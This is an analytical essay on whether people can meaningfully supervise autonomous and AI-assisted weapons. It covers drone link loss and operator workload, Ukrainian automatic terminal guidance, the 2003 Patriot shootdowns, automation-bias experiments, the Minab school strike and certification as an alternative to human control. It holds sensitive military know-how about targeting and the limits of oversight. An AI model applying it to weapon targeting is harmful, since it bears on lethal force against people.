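A drone that loses its link may be unable to tell whether jamming was the cause. Weather and terrain also interrupt the links of Ukraine's medium-range strike drones, and the drones then switch to backup navigation, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026). A supplier can cut the link too. Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine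 from its Starlink satellite service on 1 February 2026, after Russian developers had fitted terminals to large numbers of drones. If an army lets its drones continue attacking when jammed, they may also continue when a hill blocks the link.

### The last ten seconds

Suppose the operator approves the launcher, and the link fails when the munition is 400 metres away. At 40 metres per second, the munition flies unsupervised for 10 seconds before it arrives. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres, far enough to come out of a house and reach the vehicle, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres.

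The operator can allow for some of this movement. To be sure that nobody on foot will be within 50 metres of the impact, the operator has to see that nobody is within 65 metres when the link fails. If the link fails two kilometres away, the munition flies unsupervised for 50 seconds, in which a person can walk 75 metres. In that case the operator has to check everything within 125 metres, nearly four times the area.

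Even with a working link, the operator could use only part of the last ten seconds. If the video is one second old, the operator takes three seconds to react and the command takes one second to arrive, the munition flies 200 metres before it starts to turn. If it needs another 100 metres to steer clear, the operator can no longer divert it once it is within 300 metres, even without jamming. An operator who loses the link at 400 metres therefore loses only about 2.5 seconds of useful control, compared with more than 40 seconds if the link fails at two kilometres.

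Supporters of letting the munition continue its attack have a reasonable argument. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and it may be in the air for much longer than ten seconds. A munition that has lost its link also has to come down somewhere, possibly on a house. If somebody has just checked the target, finishing the attack may be the least dangerous option. But this argument gets weaker as the distance to the target grows, and it fails if the munition chooses its target after losing the link, because then nobody has checked the target.

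### Ten requests in one minute

Suppose one operator supervises ten munitions, and all ten need a decision within the same minute. The operator has six seconds for each, including the time to work out which road is on the screen. If a careful decision takes 15 seconds, the operator can make only four of the ten decisions carefully.

If the munitions need approval, any that the operator hasn't approved don't attack. But if they attack unless somebody cancels within 20 seconds, an operator who received ten requests at once and spent six seconds on each could check only three in time. The other seven munitions would attack without anybody having looked at their targets.

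Average workload can hide this problem. If ten munitions each sent one request every ten minutes, evenly spaced, the operator would have a full minute for each decision. But a single convoy could trigger all ten requests at once.

NATO requires the flight manual to state how many drones one control station can safely control. The tasks it lists for setting the minimum crew include navigation, flight-path control and communications, but not judging targets. A limit of ten drones, for example, might therefore be low enough for flying them safely but far too high for deciding what they may attack.

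### Automatic terminal guidance in Ukraine

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently both sides in Ukraine used machine vision at scale only for last-mile targeting, after an operator had chosen the target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* describes this final phase as the last several hundred metres, so losing the link at 400 metres is a realistic example.

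Some of the best direct evidence is a drone's video feed that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the drone losing its signal several times early on. After 56 seconds, a message shows that it is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later it has locked on, the display has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies in without further input. The pilot's confirmation is a real control in this case, and the attack might have failed if the link had dropped before the lock.

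Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, interviewed a pilot with the call sign Mex, who had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Mex said this would have been impossible without the guidance system. He also said the software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and would adjust to a car if he set a point two or three kilometres away during the approach. This suggests that the pilot sometimes chooses roughly where to strike and the software picks the vehicle.

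Manufacturers' claims are weaker evidence. Wood and colleagues note that the Ukrainian company TAF Drones advertises a module that "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost". According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone can strike autonomously after operators have determined the target. Neither claim is evidence of how often the drones hit the right vehicle. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle. Operators therefore have to double-check automatic locks, which they can do only while they have video.

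Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming because a thin cable carries the video and commands. The operator can keep watching and can abort until it is too late for the drone to turn away. But Euromaidan Press notes that these drones stop working if the cable breaks, and that wireless drones can carry heavier loads. CEPA described fibre-optic drones as dominating the battlefield while commanders waited for better AI. According to Trench Art, automatic guidance has also been spreading, to small attack drones on a large scale from 2025 and to medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

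Some drones now attack without an operator controlling them in flight. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones in the attack had no antennas for communicating with an operator. Meduza reports that they believe someone programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick out a target such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

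This account comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. New York Times reporters saw the computers from two similar drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. If the account is right, people made all their decisions before launch, and the most important was to aim at a petrol station in a city. Better recognition software would not have made the station a safe place to attack, and limits set before launch protect civilians only if the people setting them are trying to protect civilians.

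Ukraine is also moving towards drones that need less control in flight. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers from the Khartia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

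These tests are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike, unless choosing an area and a type of target before launch counts as the decision. Pavlov and Hunder reported that position in 2025. Ukraine has not settled in law what counts, since it has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

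### Jet-powered drones that accompany fighters

Air forces are also developing jet-powered drones, often called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. A fighter pilot would give them tasks, such as searching ahead or attacking a target, without steering them. Wood and colleagues cite Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma, which their makers intend to perform a range of tasks autonomously.

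Some of these drones have now released weapons in trials. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin's Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile by mid-July 2026. Militarnyi's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Uses Guided Bomb Against Ground Target* (2026) reported on 1 December that an MQ-28 had since used a guided bomb against a ground target for the first time. Firing a weapon shows that the drone can carry and release it, but this alone doesn't show who chose the target or what the drone would have done if its link had failed.

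The German company Helsing has tested its Centaur software on a Gripen fighter in simulated combat against another Gripen flown by a pilot. Wood and colleagues report the company's claim that the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. But a person on board supervised the test and could presumably have taken over, whereas a drone has nobody on board to do so.

Jets leave even less time for approval. At 250 metres per second (900 km/h), a drone covers 1.5 km in the six seconds an operator might have for one of ten requests. The operator may also be flying a fighter and avoiding missiles. Wood and colleagues expect the demands on the operator to grow as the drones become more numerous and sophisticated, and warn that forces may start to see the human as a bottleneck. Forces would then be tempted to ask for fewer approvals and rely more on limits set before take-off.

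The link between a fighter and its escort may be harder to jam than a link to a distant ground station, because a transmitter a few kilometres away gives a much stronger signal. But the fighter may be shot down or have to turn back, and the escort then needs instructions on whether to go home, join another fighter or continue. Under NATO's code, authorities may require a special condition when the control station is on a moving platform, as it would be in a fighter cockpit. That condition could require the escort to hold its fire after losing its link. Such a rule would be easier to accept for an escort than for a one-way munition, because the escort can bring its weapons home.

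## How well people supervise automated weapons

An abort button protects people only if the operator uses it in time. To stop the loitering munition from hitting a timber lorry, the operator has to notice that an attack is under way, understand what is on the screen, decide that the software is wrong, and send the command. If an operator had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, independent of the others, they would stop only about two-thirds of mistaken attacks (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

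### What goes wrong at each step

Operators find it hard to notice danger because usually nothing is happening. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long periods of watching a machine work properly. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the army's Patriot air-defence system. One American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators may also rely on software alerts to know when to look. Psychologists call it an error of omission when the software gives no warning and the operators miss the danger.

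The operator may not have time to understand the situation. Someone who has only been monitoring a drone has to work out which road is on the screen and what was there a minute ago, which they would already know if they had been steering it. Several requests at once make this harder, as do frequent warnings like those that distracted Watchkeeper's crews.

Operators may accept the software's answer without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. Some never look at evidence that contradicts the software, and others see it but trust the software more. Acting on wrong advice is called an error of commission. Operators can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the munition example, automation bias could lead to the lorry driver's death, and algorithm aversion could leave the launcher free to fire on a town.

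Operators need skill to intervene, and they lose that skill if software does the routine work. Airline pilots who rely heavily on autopilots have the same problem. Hawley argues that automation often increases the training a crew needs, because the crew has to know how the software behaves as well as how to do the job without it. Simulators are of limited help because the emergencies that most need a skilled person are the hardest to simulate.

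### The Patriot and its automatic mode

The best-documented failures of supervision happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system, but its crews had much the same job as the operator of an armed drone that selects its own targets.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the crew authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

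When the army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. This changed after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had used the mode in that war against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. In 1992, Hawley warned army developers about relying on automatic mode, without success. The army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

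### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2.48 a.m. local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, at about 18,000 feet, a nearby American Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

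The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because of its flight path. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing reply, which should have been a useful clue, was misleading because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used.

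The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that knowing more would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but did not focus on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

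The crew were alert and followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense". They misunderstood the situation and made the wrong decision, but most of the causes were outside the control station. A more vigilant crew with the same screen, codes and training might well have fired too.

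The RAF inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and closer coordination over airspace. The senior RAF commander who reviewed them added a cockpit warning for every type of failure and a check of the equipment with a control authority after each take-off. These changes would improve the machine's information, which may be more useful than telling crews to be more careful.

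### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley says they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the control system stayed in automatic mode. Ten days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes one of two accounts of the shootdown, the official summary from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports increased confidence that it was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary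 did not explain why both batteries and the centre had mistaken a plane for a missile.

In Hawley's account, interference between radars created a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the jet, which happened to be nearby.

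The sources also disagree about blame. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the same investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge, which he thought unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

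The second look failed in both accounts. In the official account, three groups of people checked the target, but their judgements were not independent. In Hawley's account, a single order removed the safeguard, and the officer who gave the order had forgotten or never knew what it would do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its record against missiles was very good. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

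Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. They engaged only nine missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Real targets were so rare that even a low error rate made mistakes a large share of engagements, as can happen with a vehicle detector that searches for a few launchers among many lorries. Most of the 60 or so Patriot units probably never fired at a real missile, so their crews had little chance to learn from experience what a false alarm looked like.

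The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not the war the crews were fighting. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the army to fix the identification equipment, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and to connect air-defence units so that batteries were less isolated.

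The Air Force reacted faster, and after the second shootdown it stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles arrived, but Hawley thinks the order effectively took the units out of the war, since there is often no time to ask permission to stop one.

The army later added more oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. His view carries weight because he led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns, though he had warned about automatic mode for years and may be inclined to see his warnings confirmed.

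### Testing the public and army cadets

Accident inquiries show how supervision failed, but measuring how often it succeeds requires experiments in which researchers control whether the machine is right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of each plane hidden.

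In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice round right switched about 18 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared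 with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

Switching answers after receiving advice is not necessarily automation bias, because some of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to listen to it, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

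| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Nationality | Studying at an American academy | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in easier rounds | 8% | 18% |

The last row is the most important. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the plane to find the right answer, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer gave up a correct one they could have checked. Cadets did this less than half as often, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

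Military training may explain the difference, but so may the factors in the other rows. The cadets took the test after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar, and West Point selects its students. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four out of nine, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to count nearly all of these rounds, including those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. In many of the supposed rejections, the cadet may have been right at first and kept the same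 answer.

Neither experiment reproduced the conditions in a Patriot control station. Participants were not trained operators, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, too soon for boredom to set in. They could always answer before the advice appeared, so the researchers could not measure errors of omission. Participants also saw at most ten pieces of advice, whereas a good detector may be right hundreds of times before an operator sees its first mistake.

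### Military personnel who distrusted the machine

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is the largest recent experimental study of soldiers. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on the AI, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. This is the opposite of what many critics of military AI expect. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

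In a simulation study for the Australian Army Research Centre, participants made moral decisions about lethal force. The results suggested that some people may give no weight to a decision aid's information.

These results are compatible with the Patriot shootdowns. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and the army had taught them to trust the computer, whereas the Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve an attack that might kill civilians. People may be readier to accept a machine's advice when refusing it seems to endanger themselves. If so, an operator whose base is under attack may approve targets that the same person would otherwise reject, and an office test would not reveal this.

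Procedures also affect how much people trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships. It concludes that organisations can build automation bias into their training and doctrine, so people using similar technology can behave differently. But Aegis crews also make mistakes, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The paper says that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

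### The school at Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involved AI-supported targeting, in which software helps people choose targets, rather than an autonomous drone. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though reported totals vary. President Trump publicly blamed Iran before the American investigation had finished. The investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded its findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had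 still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The fullest public account of the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which Erfan summarises. It cited officials involved in the review, who attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes too far, because AI was only one of these factors. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software that American forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The public evidence does not establish what the software recommended, who reviewed it or how long they had. If the images were out of date, even a careful reviewer could have approved the school as a target unless somebody checked when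 they were taken.

### What might help supervisors

Instructors could train operators with advice that is sometimes wrong. An operator who reviews 50 targets a day with a detector that makes one mistake in 1,000 will see a mistake about once every 20 days, but an instructor can plant one in every session. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, gives some support to this idea, finding that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Hawley also recommends hard cases over rote drills. But the army added false alarms to Patriot training after 2003 and crews still made similar mistakes in tests, so a few extra scenarios are probably not enough. Operators also need to know the detector's real error rate, or they may leave training too suspicious of a good detector.

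Some indirect evidence supports better displays of uncertainty. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, so they did use information about reliability. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. But participants learned only about the adviser in general, not whether the algorithm was unsure about a particular plane. An operator looking at a tarpaulin needs to know whether the algorithm is unsure about that object.

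Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs got people to check the evidence for themselves. The greater willingness to accept recommendations in the Israeli study is therefore an improvement only if the recommendations are right. A control station could show the operator the vehicle and ask what it is before revealing the software's label. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither compared it with showing the advice first.

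Giving each operator fewer drones should leave more time for each decision. Suppose requests arrive at random, on average twice a minute, and each takes 15 seconds to judge. The operator is busy half the time, so half of all requests have to wait. Halving the number of drones reduces that share to a quarter. This calculation doesn't show how many drones one operator can safely supervise, and neither do the aircraft experiments, because participants judged one plane at a time. An air force would have to find the limit in trials with its own crews. The trials would have to include long quiet periods, since an operator with too little to do may stop paying attention.

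Armed forces have a strong incentive to use decision aids to attack faster and with fewer staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that these aids increase the speed and scale of attacks and influence individual judgements. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. That leaves far fewer people who might recognise that a target is a school.

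A second reviewer helps only if that person can disagree with the first. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the two batteries and the command centre took one another's mistakes as confirmation. The second reviewer should therefore judge the original images before learning what the first reviewer or the software concluded, and preferably have another source of information, such as a list of schools or a flight plan. None of the experiments on aircraft identification tested pairs of reviewers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

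The Tornado would probably have survived if the operators had had more time to refuse, because the computer would have corrected its error as the plane's flight path changed. Experiments provide weaker evidence that extra time helps. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the plane, so time pressure may not have been the reason. Extra time is also much easier to allow with some weapons than with others. A battery under missile attack may not have another minute, but a loitering munition can often circle while its operator looks again, provided it does not attack without approval.

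CSET concludes that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. In a more recent case, an American cruiser shot down a friendly F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

### People make mistakes without automation too

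Supporters of automated weapons can fairly object that people were misidentifying targets long before software did. Rhem's *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* (2001) reports that in March 2001 a US Navy pilot on a training range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for the target and dropped three bombs on it, killing six people. On the same day as the Tornado shootdown, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators decided its pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. Two days later a British tank fired on another near Basra and killed two soldiers, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The Defense Science Board also lists an American aircraft that attacked a Patriot battery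 after mistaking it for an enemy one.

These cases show that a decision isn't safe simply because a human makes it. They don't show that machines do better, because nobody has counted how many targets the pilots and tank crews identified correctly. In the experiments, members of the public misidentified 47 per cent of the practice planes and cadets misidentified 23 per cent when they had no advice and no time limit. Trained crews should do much better, but this needs to be measured.

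Hawley accepts that automation is sometimes the better choice. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on approving every shot may be overwhelmed and let some through. The case for less supervision is weaker when the weapon is used to attack and the shot can be delayed.

A supervisor can be useful even if they make more mistakes than the software. Suppose the software mistakes two lorries in 100 for launchers, and an operator working alone would mistake ten. If the operator checks every target independently and both have to agree before an attack, together they will attack only 0.2 lorries in 100. But if the operator approves nine targets out of ten without looking, they will attack 1.8, which is hardly better than the software alone. The operator will also reject some real launchers, which commanders have to take into account.

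Testers could measure all of this by showing the same scenes to crews alone, to the software alone, and to crews using the software. The tests would need to include realistic shifts, rare targets and some wrong advice from the software. Without such a comparison, an air force does not know whether its operators make the weapon safer or only take the blame for its mistakes.

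## Could certification replace human control during an attack?

If operators often fail to catch a weapon's mistakes, it may be safer to rely on them less and demand more proof before the weapon enters service. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy F/A-18 pilot, argues for this in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She considers meaningful human control during an attack largely an illusion and calls her proposal "meaningful human certification".

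### Cummings's argument

For Cummings, "control" could mean that a person launches the weapon, but she sees little meaning in that if the person is 4,000 miles away. It could also mean that a person watches until impact and can abort the attack, but people do this job badly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, raises a similar worry that time pressure makes oversight "more formal than meaningful". Cummings suspects that the phrase "meaningful human control" is a red herring, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) partly blames it for the lack of progress at the UN.

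People control attacks badly because they have too much to do in too little time. A pilot about to release a bomb has to position the aircraft, look out for missiles and check for civilians. Even with perfect attention, a person needs about half a second to react. Drone operators are out of danger, but they also have to absorb a lot of information quickly, and Cummings thinks they are prone to the same biases as pilots.

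People make the most important decisions before an attack begins. If the target is a building, analysts and weapons specialists may spend weeks comparing options, and a senior official consults lawyers before approving the target. The pilot mostly carries out the plan. Cummings concludes that people have the most meaningful control when they choose the targets and the conditions for attacking them.

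She would therefore require certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed forces show that the weapon can find and engage such a target "with better than human odds". The weapon must resist hacking and be significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to unexpected events within the rules of engagement.

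In Cummings's strategic layer, a human still decides on each target. She drops only the requirement that someone supervise the weapon between launch and impact.

Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes this test against fixed, well-mapped targets. It can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike within metres of its aim point by comparing the ground with stored digital scenes, and it does this without machine learning. If a weapon could ever outperform people against moving targets too, she believes armed forces would be obliged to use it. Such a weapon might, for example, detect a child in the last few seconds and steer itself somewhere less harmful.

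But in 2019 Cummings did not think any weapon relying on learned vision could pass. She cited an experiment in which an algorithm had trouble recognizing a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine seen from odd angles. A bus on its side is rare on a road but not on a battlefield. She wanted people to keep identifying moving targets for the time being.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, repeats the call for certification and still finds computer vision inadequate. She analyzed self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. In half of them, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another third followed unexpected actions by other road users. Crashes from 2023 are weak evidence about the best detectors of late 2026, but they are better evidence of how well developers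 foresee problems. According to Cummings, developers had not anticipated either of these problems until the cars were on real roads. Certifiers might also not know what to test, which is why she wants governments to build physical test ranges and not rely on simulation.

### What her two accidents support

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided weapons. The attack killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error.

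This supports Cummings's view that the choice of target can matter more than anything the pilot does, since the bombs went where people had sent them. But it also casts doubt on her confidence in early decisions, because the planners approved the wrong building even though they were not under fire. The 2026 strike on the school at Minab raises a similar doubt, because the missiles were Tomahawks and none of the reported causes was poor aim. A weapon can pass at the design layer and still kill children if the strategic layer fails. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, but says it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

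In the other case, on 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

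The pilots were in full control and still killed people on their own side, which supports Cummings's doubts about human control during an attack. But she doesn't claim that a machine would have done better. An autonomous fighter that depended on the same controllers would also have lacked the information that the helicopters were friendly. Certification would have helped only if it covered communications with the controllers as well as the aircraft's ability to recognise a Hind.

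### Better than which people?

A machine can perform better than a tired crew but worse than a careful one. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) describes three possible standards for a narrower task, recognising when an enemy has surrendered. The machine might have to do this as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly.

In a hypothetical case, crews in combat mistake four civilian vehicles in 100 for launchers, crews who take every reasonable care mistake one, and the machine mistakes two. The machine meets the standard set by crews in combat, but not the standards of reasonable care or near perfection. Sparrow thinks that people who care only about reducing harm should accept it, because it would make war less deadly than it is now. People who think that soldiers owe surrendering enemies a duty should ask for at least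 reasonable care, since sending a machine does not reduce that duty. The argument for near perfection is that machines need not share the limits of human eyesight and attention.

Giving the human crew realistic conditions in the comparison is just as important. If a crew could watch a road for five minutes before deciding, the machine should have to outperform a crew given five minutes, not one given six seconds.

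The machine's score may also reflect human help. Cummings rejects claims that self-driving cars drive better than people, because remote staff help the cars through difficult moments. Similarly, a drone that does well in trials with an operator's help may do worse once jamming cuts the operator off.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, because a weapon's reliability depends on its users and surroundings. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to make. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* describes determining whether a machine meets the human standard as "challenging, if not impossible", because wars are so varied and uncertain.

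People don't agree on whether some targets are legitimate. Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* gives the example of a plant that American forces bombed in Iraq in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory, but the United States said that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target, so testers could not use such a case to decide whether a machine or a crew had judged better.

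### Averages and particular attacks

Every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, whereas a crew's mistakes may be unique to that crew. According to Cummings, the self-driving car company Waymo had to recall all its vehicles because they kept driving around stopped school buses. This is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt, but parents could not have learned of the danger from a good overall crash rate.

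Software has an advantage over human crews once somebody has noticed a fault, because a company can correct every copy at once, whereas an air force can't retrain all its crews overnight.

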